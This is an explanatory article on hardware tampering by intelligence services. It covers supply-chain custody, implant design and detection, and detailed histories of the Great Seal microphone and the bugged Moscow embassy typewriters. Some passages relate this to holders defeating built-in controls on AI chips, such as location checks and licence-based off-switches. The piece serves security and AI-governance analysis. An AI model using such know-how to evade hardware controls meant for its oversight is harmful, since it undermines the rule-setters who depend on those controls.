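# Hardware tampering by intelligence services, and what it means for trusting devices and the controls built into them

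## What hardware tampering is and where it can happen

Hardware tampering is the unauthorised alteration of a physical device or its firmware (the built-in software that runs hardware below the operating system) so that the device does something the people relying on it do not expect. Since 1945, intelligence services have used it to put microphones, transmitters, sabotage code and explosives into equipment that their targets trusted. An implant is any part, circuit or piece of code that they secretly add. Implants range from crude devices, such as a microphone behind a wall ornament, to malicious changes to a chip's circuitry, which engineers call hardware trojans.

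A buyer needs a way to know that a device does only what the seller says it does. A government that relies on equipment to enforce a rule can face the same problem, even when someone else holds the equipment.

Software can be checked fairly well. A computer can calculate a short fingerprint of a program, compare it with the one the publisher signed, and refuse to run the program if the two differ. In *Supply Chain Security Talk*, the hardware designer Bunnie (2019) pointed out that hardware has no equivalent. To check a device that thoroughly, someone would have to take it apart and inspect every transistor and wire, and it would probably never work again. So buyers check the design files or the factory, and trust that nothing changed between the check and when they use the device.

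Testing the finished product can miss tampering. Brookings' *Ensuring Hardware Cybersecurity*, a think-tank paper, gives the example of a company that buys a block of circuitry designed to add six to any number. Testers feed it a hundred thousand numbers and get the right answer every time. But the block also contains a hidden circuit that responds only to the number 126,321,204, which no tester happens to try. In *The Die is Cast*, Levine (2020) reviewed the available detection methods and concluded that none can settle whether someone has tampered with a chip. The most thorough method, which strips the chip down under an electron microscope and compares its layout with a trusted design, partly or wholly destroys the chip.

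### Who has the device, and when

A device's supply chain is everyone who designs, makes, assembles, ships, sells, installs and repairs it. At every point someone has custody, meaning physical control of the device, and so has the chance to alter or examine it. The industry has no standard list of stages, as Intel engineer Matthew Areno acknowledged at the event described in *Workshop on Enhancing Security of Devices and Components Across the Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Kuhn and colleagues, 2025). The simple list used here runs from design through fabrication, assembly, shipping and installation to repair.

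During design, having custody of a chip means having access to its files. A chip company rarely designs a whole chip itself. It licenses ready-made blocks from some firms and uses design software from others, and by the Brookings paper's estimate, hundreds of people can easily have access to a single design. Unlike anyone later in the chain, a dishonest designer knows which inputs almost never occur and can pick one to set off the hidden circuit. In *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues (2025) tried to rank the danger on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 means that the designer, the manufacturer and the integrator (who combines the blocks) are all colluding. The threat falls to 8 without the manufacturer and to 6 without the designer, though these scores show only which threats are greater, not by how much.

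Most chip designers don't own a factory, so they send the finished layout to a foundry, which turns it into masks, the stencils for printing circuits onto silicon. A foundry could swap a mask or, as Levine explains, change the chemicals that set a transistor's electrical properties. The Brookings paper rates this as very difficult, because the change is likely to cause faults that later tests would pick up.

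Attackers sometimes use focused ion beams, which add or remove tiny amounts of material, to alter chips after manufacture, according to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025). Rekhi and colleagues therefore go slightly too far in saying that nobody can insert a trojan into a chip's circuitry once it is packaged. But ion-beam editing is laboratory work on individual chips, so someone who wants to tamper with many devices after packaging will usually replace the whole chip, add something next to it or rewrite its firmware.

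Assembly plants solder the chips onto circuit boards. In *Modchips of the State*, a conference talk, the security researcher Trammell Hudson described his visits to board and assembly factories in China. Optical scanners there compare each bare board with its design file, and electrical probes test the connections, so extra wiring is hard to add unnoticed. Swapping parts is much easier. One company told Hudson that without its own representative on site, there was a 100% chance of the factory loading its machines with cheap substitutes. The factory would do this for profit, but a spy could swap parts in the same way. A spy would have trouble targeting a particular customer, though, because a factory seldom knows where a given board will end up. An implant added there may reach many customers, and any of them might find it.

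Interdiction lets an intelligence service target a particular buyer by intercepting a shipment, altering the goods and sending them on. Areno (2020), in *Supply Chain Threats Against Integrated Circuits*, stresses that the product has by then already passed its most extensive tests. According to Hudson's talk, the alteration also stays confined to one target, and if the target finds it, blame is hard to assign because so many people have handled the parcel. The US National Security Agency (NSA) used this method on Cisco routers bound for Syria's telephone company, a case Bruce Schneier cites in *Supply-Chain Security and Trust* (Schneier on Security, 2019).

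Resellers also have custody of hardware, and some sell fake parts. In 2011 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, set up a fictitious company and asked for quotes on military-grade chips with part numbers that did not exist. Levine recounts that the company received at least 40 offers from vendors in China, and that a handful of the vendors delivered bogus parts.

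The people who install a device may be the buyer's own staff, a contractor or the supplier's engineers. They can change its settings and load firmware, including a malicious version if the device does not check firmware signatures. Repairs provide another opportunity to tamper, sometimes years later. *SenTrojan* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study of trojans in sensors, notes that maintenance staff can directly access the circuit board, where they can replace parts or change the wiring. Any changes must fit in the limited space inside the device and leave it working. But factory inspection is long over, and routine tests after a service are unlikely to reveal a change that does not affect normal behaviour.

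A careful buyer can check for tampering at the later stages. NIST's *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices* (2022), a guide from the American standards agency, demonstrates how organisations can verify that a computer's components and firmware are genuine and unaltered. These checks need a trustworthy reference to compare the device with. The comparison is worthless if whoever altered the device also controls the reference, as Wang and colleagues observe of corrupt designers.

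### What an implant needs

Besides access to a device, an attacker needs a place to hide the implant, a source of power, a trigger, and some way for the implant to send data out or cause an effect. Engineers classify hardware trojans by similar features. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020), for example, sorts them by location, physical form, means of activation and payload, among other things.

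Hudson built an implant to find out how little one needs in order to work. He designed it to replace a resistor about a millimetre across, on the line that carries firmware from a memory chip to the controller that manages a server, though his prototype was somewhat larger. It drew its power from the current in the data line and had no connection to the power supply. It activated when it detected the pattern of data that passes as the controller starts up. It could only turn ones in that data into zeros, but this was enough to write a short program into an empty stretch of the controller's settings, and the controller then ran the program. Hudson reports in *Modchips of the State* that the physical version worked about one time in 80, and he regarded the remaining work as a matter of engineering.

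Code is the easiest implant to hide, since a firmware implant adds no physical part. Securing Hardware's *hardware implants* describes a cheap way to disguise a physical implant by putting a tiny processor in a package that normally holds a common component. According to the same article, putting malicious software on 10,000 machines is a system management problem, whereas putting malicious hardware on them starts as a problem of recruiting people.

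An implant's power supply limits how long it can work. Batteries run down, so equipment that plugs into the wall is an attractive place to hide an implant. The microphone that Soviet intelligence hid in a carved Great Seal for the American ambassador in Moscow had no power source of its own and worked only while a radio beam from outside supplied energy.

Some implants run all the time. The others stay dormant until triggered by an internal event, such as a date, or by a signal from outside. Using an outside signal to switch a hidden function on or off is called remote activation. It appeals to attackers because a dormant implant gives a searcher very little to detect. Trigger conditions can be quite specific. The Brookings paper gives the hypothetical example of a satellite-navigation chip that works perfectly until it enters a certain region after a certain date, and from then on reports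 positions a few hundred feet off.

An implant does not have to send any data. It can falsify a reading or stop a machine, and the pagers that exploded in Lebanon in 2024 only had to receive a signal. An implant used for spying does need a way to get data out, whether by radio, through the target's own network, or through someone who returns to collect it.

Each of these needs gives a searcher something to look for. An X-ray may show a part that isn't in the drawings, and Areno notes that a counterfeit component may draw unusual power or run at the wrong speed when switched on, which inspectors will miss if they only look at the board. Testing the obvious place isn't enough either. Reading out the memory chip in Hudson's server would have revealed nothing, because his implant changed the data after it had left the memory.

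### Who is tampering, and who is relying on the device

Manufacturers offer three main kinds of protection. Tamper-evident features, such as seals, show that someone has opened or altered the device. Tamper resistance makes opening or altering it difficult, which O'Gara and colleagues define as too expensive for some of the relevant attackers but not all. Tamper response erases secrets or disables the device when someone opens it. Sales brochures also promise "tamper-proof" products, but according to the encyclopedia entry *Tamper Evidence*, the engineers who build them tend to see that as a goal.

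How much any of this is worth depends on who is doing the tampering, and here two situations are easy to confuse.

In outsider tampering, someone secretly alters a device that its holder (whoever possesses it) trusts, as when an embassy's typewriter is bugged. The holder is the victim, so it wants to know whether the device has been altered and will willingly let an expert take it apart.

In holder tampering, the party that has the device alters it. This harms the rule-setter, a government or company that wants the device to obey a limit wherever it is. For example, a household might slow its electricity meter, which harms the power company. An expert who wants to inspect the device then needs permission from the holder, who is also the suspect.

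Nearly all the famous spy cases involve outsider tampering. Holder tampering is the threat to built-in controls, which are functions in a chip that report on its use or limit it on behalf of whoever sets the rules. One example is the location checks that some governments and researchers want in AI chips.

An outsider who bugs a device may have it for only a few hours and must return it in working order, with the new function concealed inside. The device's holder has years, a laboratory, and perhaps a stock of identical devices to ruin while learning how they work. He usually wants to remove or fool a function rather than add one, so he may not need a hiding place or a trigger. The success or failure of a bugging operation is therefore poor evidence of whether a holder could defeat a control.

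It also matters whether the holder minds being discovered. O'Gara and colleagues adopt a distinction between covert settings, in which attackers will spend heavily but want to avoid getting caught, and open ones, in which they do not care. A seal can deter a covert attacker if somebody inspects it. Ansari (2026) builds on this in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, arguing that controls on states should aim to make attacks leave detectable evidence, much as nuclear inspections do, because perfect resistance is unattainable. If a state breaks the seal openly, evidence adds nothing, and the rule-setter can rely only on resistance and response.

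The same chip can raise concerns about both tampering by its holder and misuse of its built-in controls. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes chips that stop working without a valid licence. The design is meant to prevent holders from unlocking the chips in large numbers, and to prevent anyone from using the off-switches to block legitimate work or secretly extract data. A holder who distrusts whoever sets the rules will see a built-in control as a possible implant, and will want to examine it for that reason alone.

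### Grading the evidence

Secret services seldom publish their operations, and what the public knows about them comes from sources of very uneven quality. From strongest to weakest, the evidence for a case can be:

1. a device that someone recovered and examined;
2. an official account that a government has declassified;
3. a leaked document;
4. testimony from people who took part;
5. an anonymous claim, with no device to show for it.

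The order is rough, and a case may rest on several of these together. The top grade requires examining the hardware. When Sophia D'Antoine of River Loop Security took apart a server board from the American manufacturer Supermicro, she found a component on a test pad where it did not seem to belong, and an X-ray showed it to be an ordinary inductor. Even a genuine implant may not reveal who put it there. Official accounts come from agencies with reputations to protect, and participants have reasons to exaggerate. Even an authentic leaked document can be incomplete. The NSA catalogue of implants that Hudson discusses lists what the agency could install, but not where it did so.

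A claim at the bottom of the scale prompted D'Antoine's search. In 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek, citing 17 unnamed people, reported that Chinese operatives had planted chips on Supermicro boards. Amazon, Apple and Supermicro all denied it, and the magazine's picture of the chip was an illustration. In Light Blue Touchpaper's *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, Theo Markettos of Cambridge University examined the engineering and thought the attack made technical sense, but conceded that there were "few facts, and much supposition". Hudson's working prototype strengthens the engineering case, but it doesn't belong on the scale because it isn't evidence that anyone carried out the attack.

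## The Thing: a microphone with no power source, 1945 to 1952

The microphone in the Great Seal is better documented than the chip that Bloomberg described, which nobody has publicly produced. An American technician pulled the microphone out of the carving in September 1952, and the FBI's laboratory measured it, photographed it and got it working again. The Americans nicknamed it the Thing because at first they didn't know how it worked. The FBI's report (1952) stayed secret until 2019, so many older accounts rely on memory and guesswork.

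Soviet schoolchildren gave the carving to Averell Harriman, the American ambassador in Moscow, on 4 August 1945, according to the NSA museum page *Cold War* (2021). In ASIS International's *A Trojan Seal* (2010), however, a former technology chief of the State Department's security service writes that the giver was an anonymous Russian and that the carving spent some months in storage. The carving, a maple disc about 22 inches across and nearly four inches thick, ended up in the study of Spaso House, the ambassador's residence. Harriman left it there for his successor because it was too big to pack.

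Most accounts credit the device to Leon Theremin, the Russian physicist who invented the electronic instrument named after him. According to *The Great Seal Bug* (Reuvers and Simons, 2015), he lived in the United States from 1927 to 1938, and after his return the Soviet authorities imprisoned him and put him to work in a secret laboratory for captive scientists. Winfield Koch of RCA, the American company that made Theremin's instrument, had already patented a similar microphone in 1941, and Theremin may have known of Koch's work. The FBI report names no designer, so the attribution to Theremin rests on later accounts.

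### How it worked

The device was a silver-plated copper cylinder, about an inch across and three quarters of an inch long. A thin metal membrane closed one end. A post rose from the other end through the middle of the cylinder and ended in a flat disc very close to the membrane. A nine-inch antenna entered through the side. The device weighed 1.1 ounces (31 grams) and had no battery, wires or electronic components.

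A hollow metal cylinder resonates at particular radio frequencies, much as a bottle gives a particular note when someone blows across the top. Engineers treat this kind of cavity as a circuit with an inductance L, which opposes changes in current, and a capacitance C, which stores charge. It resonates at the frequency

f = 1/(2π√(LC))

The disc and the membrane act as the two plates of a capacitor. If each has area A and the gap between them is d, then

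C = εA/d

where ε is a constant that depends on what fills the gap, in this case air.

To listen, Soviet operators aimed a radio beam at the house. The antenna picked up some of the beam and fed it into the cavity. Speech in the study passed through pinholes in the wood under the eagle's beak and made the membrane vibrate. When the membrane moved towards the disc, d shrank, C rose and f fell, and the reverse happened when it moved away. The cavity therefore drifted in and out of tune with the beam, which changed how much of the beam it absorbed and how much it sent back. Hemour, Barbot and colleagues, who rebuilt the device from the FBI's drawings, describe the result in *Au-delà des économies d'énergie* (2024) as amplitude modulation: the strength of the reflected signal rises and falls with the speech, as in AM radio. A receiver outside turned those changes back into sound.

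The membrane's movements are tiny. Pursglove's January 1962 magazine article, *How Russian Spy Radios Work*, gives the inductance as a hundredth of a microhenry. To resonate at 1,700 MHz, the cavity then needs a capacitance of about 0.88 picofarads. Reuvers and Simons cite a report that puts the gap at 230 micrometres. If all the capacitance is in the gap, and a sound pushes the membrane in by 0.23 micrometres, a thousandth of the gap, the capacitance rises by a thousandth. The frequency varies inversely with the square root of the capacitance, so it falls by only half as much, from 1,700 to 1,699.15 MHz. Ordinary conversation moves the air, and a very light membrane with it, by closer to a hundredth of a micrometre, which shifts the frequency by about 37 kHz.

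That is a small shift even for a sharply tuned cavity. Pursglove reports a State Department estimate that this one could have responded to a band as narrow as 1.7 MHz. An operator would do best to tune the beam slightly to one side of the resonance, where the response falls off steeply and a shift of 37 kHz changes the echo by a few per cent. A narrower gap makes the effect stronger. Engineers at the US Army's Signal Corps built a copy with a gap of 25 micrometres and, according to Reuvers and Simons, measured a modulation of about 50%.

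Sources disagree about the frequency. Pursglove gives around 1,600 MHz. Some later authors argued that the Soviets sent a beam at a fraction of the resonant frequency, such as 567 MHz, and that the device returned a signal at three times that frequency, which would have kept the beam from masking the signal. The FBI's figure of approximately 1,700 MHz deserves more weight because its staff measured the device itself. According to Reuvers and Simons, the FBI report also confirms that the returned signal had the same frequency as the beam. However, the laboratory replaced the damaged original membrane, so the device's tuning in Moscow may have been slightly different.

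With about two watts, the American engineers could listen from only roughly 100 feet away with no wall directly in between, and the seal's wood greatly reduced the range. The Soviet transmitter was therefore probably powerful, close by, or both. The CIA's *Compromise of the Great Seal* puts it in a parked car. Reuvers and Simons think a nearby building is more likely, because a van that kept parking outside for years would have attracted attention.

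### The searches

In autumn 1951 a British officer in Moscow was monitoring Soviet air force radio when he heard the voice of the British air attaché. An engineer who came to investigate found no microphone but reported strong radio signals while the device was operating, which led the British to suspect some kind of resonator.

The Americans had a similar experience that autumn. NSA's 2018 history article *“The Thing” and I* describes how an Army officer in the chancery, the embassy's office building, picked up a conversation from the ambassador's office on a wideband receiver. The officer's assistant walked around the ambassador's office saying "This is the north corner, this is the east corner", presumably to help locate the microphone. The signal quickly disappeared. Within a few weeks, State Department technicians took the room apart but found nothing.

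Reuvers and Simons think the conversation came from Spaso House, which would mean the technicians dismantled a room in the wrong building. If the NSA article is right, the chancery may have had its own device that nobody recovered.

State Department engineers checked the carving with a metal detector in 1951. ASIS International's article says they scanned it twice, and that the detector picked up the screws and studs on the back but nothing in the middle. The article attributes the lack of a signal there to the device's metal, which contained no iron. But an empty carving would have given the same result, so the scans don't show whether the device was already there.

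Early in 1952, Soviet workers redecorated Spaso House for the next ambassador, George Kennan, who suspected them of planting microphones. Several more searches found none. In September, Joseph Bezjian, a State Department security engineer, searched the chancery again and also found none. He believed that the Soviets had removed their devices before earlier search teams arrived, so this time he hid that he was searching.

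Bezjian moved into Spaso House as a guest for three days, had people to dinner and played bridge. Sam Janey, the embassy's personnel officer, smuggled in the search equipment, and the two men locked it in a safe. That evening Kennan dictated to his secretary an old dispatch that sounded like a classified memo but that the government had already published. In the attic, Bezjian switched on a receiver that could pick up a wide range of frequencies without tuning, and within moments heard Kennan's voice.

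Bezjian sent Janey down with a note telling Kennan to keep dictating, then followed with the receiver. The signal was strongest in one corner of the study. Janey removed the objects from a table there one by one, but the signal didn't change. The seal hung above the table. Bezjian thought it might be covering something in the wall, so he took it down and put it on an armchair, and the signal then came from the chair. He had been in the room for about four minutes. Then he bumped the seal and the signal stopped. It came back for a moment before stopping for good.

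Bezjian sent the others out in case of a booby trap and split the carving open with a mason's hammer. He and Janey then broke into the wall behind it, looking for wires or a power source, and gave up at three in the morning. Bezjian slept with the device under his pillow. The State Department's official history dates the discovery to 12 September, but Reuvers and Simons prefer the 10th, because an FBI memo dated the 11th already discusses it.

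### When the listening began

The CIA's account implies that the Soviets were listening from 1945, and an older NSA museum text says they eavesdropped for six years. But according to the NSA's 2018 article, nobody has determined when the device started collecting, and the State Department's security service's best estimate is that someone placed it in the residence just before Ambassador Alan Kirk arrived in 1949.

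The same article says that the carving was probably in storage until a renovation that year. This is almost certainly wrong. Hemour and colleagues reproduce an image from American coverage of Secretary of State George Marshall's visit to Moscow in March and April 1947, and it shows the carving on the wall. Walter Bedell Smith, the ambassador at the time, remembered it hanging in the study for his entire posting except for about a week before Marshall came, when a Russian handyman took it away to mend a crack in the rim. Someone could still have added the device in 1949, when the carving was already on the wall.

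The device sat in a small hollow in the carving, with a crude groove for its antenna. The FBI estimated that someone could have cut the groove and fitted the device in under two hours, not counting the time needed to open the carving, glue it back together and hide the marks. The carving also contained a much larger recess, about 16 inches long, which looked like the work of a professional woodworker. The FBI thought this recess had probably held an earlier microphone, either a battery-powered transmitter or a bigger cavity that worked at a lower frequency. Its examiners looked for discolouration that might show when each recess was cut, but found none.

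Both dates could therefore be partly right. The carving may have arrived in 1945 with one device inside, and Soviet intelligence may have later replaced it with the one Bezjian found. They could have done so during the handyman's week in 1947 or the building work in 1949 and 1952, but nobody has shown that they did. If the first device ran on batteries, the listening may have stopped for long periods.

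### Finding a device that stays silent

The FBI received the device on 15 September 1952. Its own test equipment only went up to 400 MHz, so it borrowed better equipment for a day, and examinations on the 16th and 17th established the basic principle. The Naval Research Laboratory then developed the theory and built detection equipment, and had a first set ready in early October. According to the NSA article, the laboratory took six weeks to explain the device and produce the equipment. Peter Wright, a British engineer who later became MI5's principal scientist, claimed in his memoirs that the Americans had been baffled and that he solved the puzzle for them in ten weeks. The FBI's papers contradict his claim that the Americans were baffled.

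The Navy's detection set had three parts: a transmitter covering 65 to 3,000 MHz, a source of sound to make any hidden membrane vibrate, and a receiver to pick up the echo. Searchers could use it to activate a passive device themselves instead of waiting for the Soviets to do it, but the eavesdroppers might detect the searchers' beam. The FBI advised teams searching in secret to use only the receiver, keep up a normal conversation and rely on the enemy's beam, as Bezjian had done.

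Soviet operators could stop the beam whenever they suspected a search, and the assistant who walked around the office calling out its corners had given them good reason to suspect one. This case of remote activation supports a fairly narrow lesson, that a search for transmissions cannot find such a device while no beam is activating it. Searchers could have found the device at any time by opening the carving. They could also have found it with a beam of their own, but only if they knew that such devices existed and roughly which frequencies to try.

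The FBI warned that its equipment could detect only this type of microphone, and suggested that diplomats also hold sensitive talks inside a portable enclosure, perhaps a heavy cloth tent lined with metal foil. Searchers in Moscow never found another such device, and ASIS International's article suggests that the Soviets had removed any others. But in March 1953 the *Washington Evening Star* reported a similar device in the British ambassador's office, hidden in the tail of a carved lion, though Reuvers and Simons cite no official confirmation.

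The US government said little in public about the device until May 1960, when the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane and accused Washington of aggression at the United Nations. The State Department's *Spies, Leaks, Bugs, and Diplomats* recounts that Ambassador Henry Cabot Lodge responded by showing the Security Council the bugged seal and saying that the United States had found more than 100 other hidden listening devices in its embassies and residences in the Soviet bloc.

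By then the CIA was using the idea itself. It began a research programme called EASYCHAIR in 1954, mostly at a Dutch radar laboratory, and in 1958 used the technology to listen to the Soviet embassy in The Hague for more than six months. The cavity was harder to copy than expected, and the Dutch engineers didn't have a reliable version until 1965. Anyone with a suitable receiver could also detect the outside beam, and the Soviets built such a receiver into a briefcase to warn of strong signals between 100 MHz and 12 GHz. By 1965 the CIA had lost interest in passive devices, mainly because they needed strong beams, and had turned to low-power transmitters. Soviet intelligence would also use low-power transmitters in the American embassy's typewriters.

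## Bugged typewriters in the Moscow embassy, 1976 to 1984

Between 1976 and 1984, Soviet intelligence installed implants in 16 IBM Selectric typewriters, 13 at the American embassy in Moscow and three at the consulate in Leningrad. Each implant sensed which keys a typist pressed and radioed the keystrokes to a nearby listening post, so it captured text before anyone encrypted it. Unlike the Thing, it had its own transmitter and power supply.

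The evidence is about as good as any in this field, because NSA engineers recovered the implants, took them apart and worked out how they operated. *Learning from the Enemy* (Maneki, 2012) uses internal reports and interviews with the people involved to describe Project GUNMAN, the operation that found the implants. Maneki was an NSA historian, and the account reflects well on the NSA and badly on the State Department, so its judgments about who missed what may be biased.

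### How the implant read the keys

The Selectric typed with a single ball that had all the characters on its surface and turned and tilted to bring the right one into place, whereas most typewriters of the time swung a separate metal arm at the paper for each letter. On most Selectrics, the ball held 88 characters in four rows. The shift key turned the ball halfway round to reach the capitals, so 44 keys could type all 88 characters.

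Pressing a key moved some combination of six small metal arms, and these set the position of the ball. Crypto Museum's *IBM Selectric Bug*, a technical reconstruction, explains the code. Two of the arms selected one of the four rows. The other four set the rotation R, counted in steps to either side of the centre:

R = 5 − (a + 2b + 2c + 5d)

Here a, b, c and d are each 1 if the arm moves and 0 if it doesn't. The ball can turn anywhere from five steps one way, when no arm moves, to five steps the other way, when all four do. That gives 11 positions in each of four rows, or 44 in all, one for every key. Anyone who could sense the six arms would know which key the typist had pressed, but not whether the shift key was down.

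Soviet engineers replaced the arms with copies made of a metal that can't be magnetised, and put a strong magnet in the tip of each. They also replaced an aluminium support bar that ran across the machine beside those tips with a hollow one containing six magnetic sensors, the electronics and a transmitter. A magnet's field passes through aluminium, so the sensors could detect the arms moving without a hole in the bar. Part of the typewriter's linkage served as the antenna. NSA engineers told Maneki that the bar looked like a single piece of metal and was hard to open.

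The implant reduced each keystroke to a four-bit word, stored eight of these words and then sent them in one short burst, in the 30, 60 or 90 MHz range. It couldn't sense the space bar. A typist working at 60 words a minute presses about four other keys a second, which would fill the store about every two seconds. The Soviets put the bursts in the same frequency bands as their television stations, whose strong signals would mask the implant's weak one. They could also switch the implants on and off from outside.

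How the bursts reached the listening post is less certain. CBS Evening News' *Electronic Spy Operation* (1985), which made the affair public, reported antennas hidden in the embassy walls. Crypto Museum considers that unlikely because the Americans had inspected the building thoroughly. But inspectors found an antenna in a chimney in 1978, and an older, partly declassified NSA history notes that it had been cut to the right length for 60 and 90 MHz. The typewriter's heavy aluminium frame would have weakened the signal, so the early implants may have needed the antenna as a relay.

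### Sixteen values for 44 keys

Six arms give six bits, which is enough to identify each of the 44 keys. A four-bit signal can take only 2⁴ = 16 values, so each value had to stand for an average of 44/16 = 2.75 keys, and the listeners couldn't tell from the signal alone which of those keys the typist had pressed.

The NSA has not published a list of which keys shared a value. Crypto Museum offers what it calls an educated guess, based on how often each letter occurs in English. In this guess, the nine most common letters each have their own value, the other 17 share six values, and punctuation has the last one.

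Suppose that M, W and F share one value, B, V and K another, and Y, G and P a third. The word "embassy" then arrives with four letters certain (E, A, S and S) and three in doubt. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways to read it, but only one is an English word. Short words are harder because more of their readings can be real words. "Pay" has nine readings, and "gap", "gag" and "yap" are among them, so the listener has to use the rest of the sentence to choose between them. The implant didn't transmit spaces, so the listener first had to work out where each word began.

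This works because ordinary language is repetitive and predictable, but it works much less well for numbers. If the digits 3 and 5 shared a value, a sentence's grammar would not show whether a meeting was at three or five.

Crypto Museum also considers that the implant may have spread each six-bit keystroke over more than one four-bit word, and so lost nothing. Maneki's account fits the lossy version better, because it describes a store of eight four-bit characters, one word for each, and says that NSA analysts had to use probability to work out how the Soviets had likely recovered the text.

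The implant couldn't detect space, tab or backspace, because those keys didn't move the ball. It also missed the hyphen, though the sources disagree about why. Maneki writes that the ball stayed still for a hyphen. Crypto Museum says the ball did turn, but the hyphen was the only character for which none of the six arms moved. The implant also couldn't sense the shift key, so a closing bracket was recorded as the digit on the same key. In Crypto Museum's example, a note about "room A-23" in brackets comes out as "rooma239", which a listener could easily take for room 239.

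### Getting into the typewriters

Maneki reports an estimate by NSA engineers that a skilled technician could install an implant in half an hour. Making one took far longer, because Soviet workshops had to copy IBM's parts accurately, hollow out the bar and build advanced circuits to fit inside it. They could do this work before the typewriter arrived, so the technician only had to swap parts.

No American seems to have helped. The FBI thought Soviet intelligence most likely bugged the typewriters while Soviet customs had them, before they reached the embassy or the consulate. The older NSA history is less definite and suggests it happened in Poland or Moscow. Either way this would be interdiction, but that is an inference from the shipping arrangements, since nobody has described doing it.

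The rules required equipment for classified work to travel with couriers, which should have prevented the tampering, but a small share went by ordinary freight with the office furniture. The KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, could identify the typewriters worth bugging by their Tempest modifications, which reduce the stray signals that electrical equipment gives off and that an eavesdropper can sometimes turn back into text.

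The pattern of finds is consistent with this. The NSA first replaced typewriters in the embassy's most sensitive offices, and six of the 44 that came back contained implants (about 14%). Seven of the embassy's other 200 or so typewriters had them (between 3% and 4%). The older history gives ten for the first batch instead of six, which would make the difference larger. A State Department security veteran recalled in The Foreign Service Journal (2024) that the Soviets couldn't control where in the building a typewriter went, so they bugged as many as they could. Only 13 of about 250 were bugged, so the Soviets must have had few chances to tamper with unguarded typewriters.

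The NSA identified five generations of implant. Three ran on batteries, with eight, nine or ten cells, and two ran on mains electricity. Crypto Museum has compiled the delivery dates from the NSA's account:

| Shipped | Destination | Typewriters | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1976 | Moscow | 1 | battery |
| April 1977 | Moscow | 2 | battery |
| April 1977 | Leningrad | 2 | battery |
| November 1977 | Moscow | 1 | mains |
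| February 1982 | Moscow | 5 | mains |
| March 1982 | Leningrad | 1 | battery |
| January 1984 | Moscow | 4 | mains |

The operation lasted about eight years, but most of the typewriters were there for much less time. Ten of the 16 arrived in 1982 or later, and four had been in use for only about six months when the NSA found the first implant.

Later battery-powered models had a test point behind a screw, where someone could insert a probe to check whether the batteries still worked. This would have been useful before delivery, and afterwards to anyone with access to the typewriter. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on Security at the United States Missions in Moscow* (1987), the embassy employed more than 200 Soviet citizens in support jobs in the mid-1980s, though no source alleges that any of them checked the batteries.

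Nobody knows how much the Soviets learned. The FBI tried to establish when each typewriter had arrived and who had used it, but the State Department destroyed such records every two years, and the staff who might have remembered had moved to other posts. According to the NSA history, the deputy chief of mission, the human rights officer and the consul general in Leningrad were among those who used bugged typewriters. Some of the best information came from the agricultural attaché's typewriter, although that office was considered less sensitive.

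### Why the inspections failed

American teams regularly swept the embassy for listening devices, but much of their equipment dated from the 1950s. Their spectrum analysers, which display the radio signals present at each frequency, were too slow to register the implants' short bursts. Newer analysers could add up the energy they received over time, and Maneki thinks these might have caught the signal, but only with luck. Someone would have had to be typing on a bugged machine, with the implant switched on, while the analyser was tuned to the right range.

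The Soviets could also turn the implants off when an inspection team was nearby, the same defence that had protected the Thing. By the 1970s the Americans had nonlinear junction detectors, which could find a circuit even when it was switched off. These detectors send out a radio signal and check for harmonics (exact multiples of the original frequency), which transistors and diodes return even without power. But the Soviets evidently knew about the detectors, because they had built the implant to filter out harmonics.

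An X-ray can reveal an implant whether or not it is transmitting, and in 1978 a technician X-rayed typewriters in the embassy. The technician assumed that any implant would run on mains power, so X-rayed only the motor, the switch and the start capacitor. Maneki explains that the implants of the time ran on batteries and left those parts unchanged. According to the delivery dates in the same history, four bugged typewriters had gone to Moscow by then, and this explanation fits only three of them. The fourth ran on mains power, but it may not have been among those the technician examined.

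The chimney antenna was found in the same year, and American intelligence never worked out its purpose. The Soviets' treatment of their own typewriters was another clue. They banned their staff from using electric typewriters for classified work, sent manual ones to their embassies only by diplomatic pouch, and kept those in sealed containers when not in use. The State Department took no steps to protect its own typewriters.

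### The swap

In August 1983 an ally warned the NSA that it had found a Soviet implant in its embassy, and the NSA sent analysts to look at it. Maneki doesn't name the country, but it was probably France. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The World* (1985), the French magazine Le Point cited a secret government report that the Soviets had bugged six teleprinters at the French embassy in Moscow in late 1976 and that the French found the bugs in January 1983. The story appeared during what another press report, *Soviets Spied on Embassy, French Say*, called a spate of officially inspired leaks, so the French government may well have wanted it published.

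The foreign implant was very different from the ones later found in the typewriters. But the analysts concluded that its parts must have come from a large, modern manufacturing operation, and that nobody would build one of those to attack a single embassy.

Walter Deeley, who ran communications security at the NSA, wanted to replace all the embassy's electronic equipment and examine the old machines in the United States rather than search again in Moscow. There the NSA could take them apart properly without the Soviets knowing. President Reagan approved the plan in February 1984, and Deeley gave the staff 100 days to get the new equipment to Moscow.

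The embassy had no central inventory, and its diagrams often didn't match its equipment. The NSA collected about ten tons of replacements and shipped them in May. Ambassador Arthur Hartman, who learned of the plan from a handwritten note, told the staff they were getting better communications equipment. After the first day of deliveries, the Soviets shut off power to the embassy's lift for maintenance, so the team had to carry most of the equipment up and down the stairs.

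According to the older NSA history, planners had overlooked the typewriters and added them to the swap at the last moment. IBM's factory could spare only 50. The official in charge of the swap later said that if those hadn't arrived in time, "I would have shipped without them without a wink".

About 25 people searched the returned equipment, starting with the cipher machines, which seemed the most likely target. They inspected each item by eye, X-rayed it and compared the images with those of a copy they knew was clean. For two months they found nothing. Deeley offered a $5,000 bonus to whoever found the first implant.

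On the evening of 23 July 1984, a technician named Michael Arneson noticed something extra at the power switch of a Selectric. He X-rayed the whole typewriter and saw a mass of circuitry around the keyboard. The next morning, engineers argued about whether it was an implant, because some Selectrics had a memory, which could explain the extra circuits. The location persuaded them that it was, since nobody had an innocent reason to put so many components inside a metal bar.

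Arneson found the implant through the same parts the technician had photographed in 1978. Mains power meant that the Soviets no longer had to worry about flat batteries, but it required a modified switch that revealed the implant.

Comparing a device with a known-good copy has a large advantage over the earlier sweeps because the searchers don't need to know what an implant looks like or how it communicates, and the implant doesn't have to be on. They do need a copy of exactly the same model, as the argument about memory circuits shows, and the freedom to open the device.

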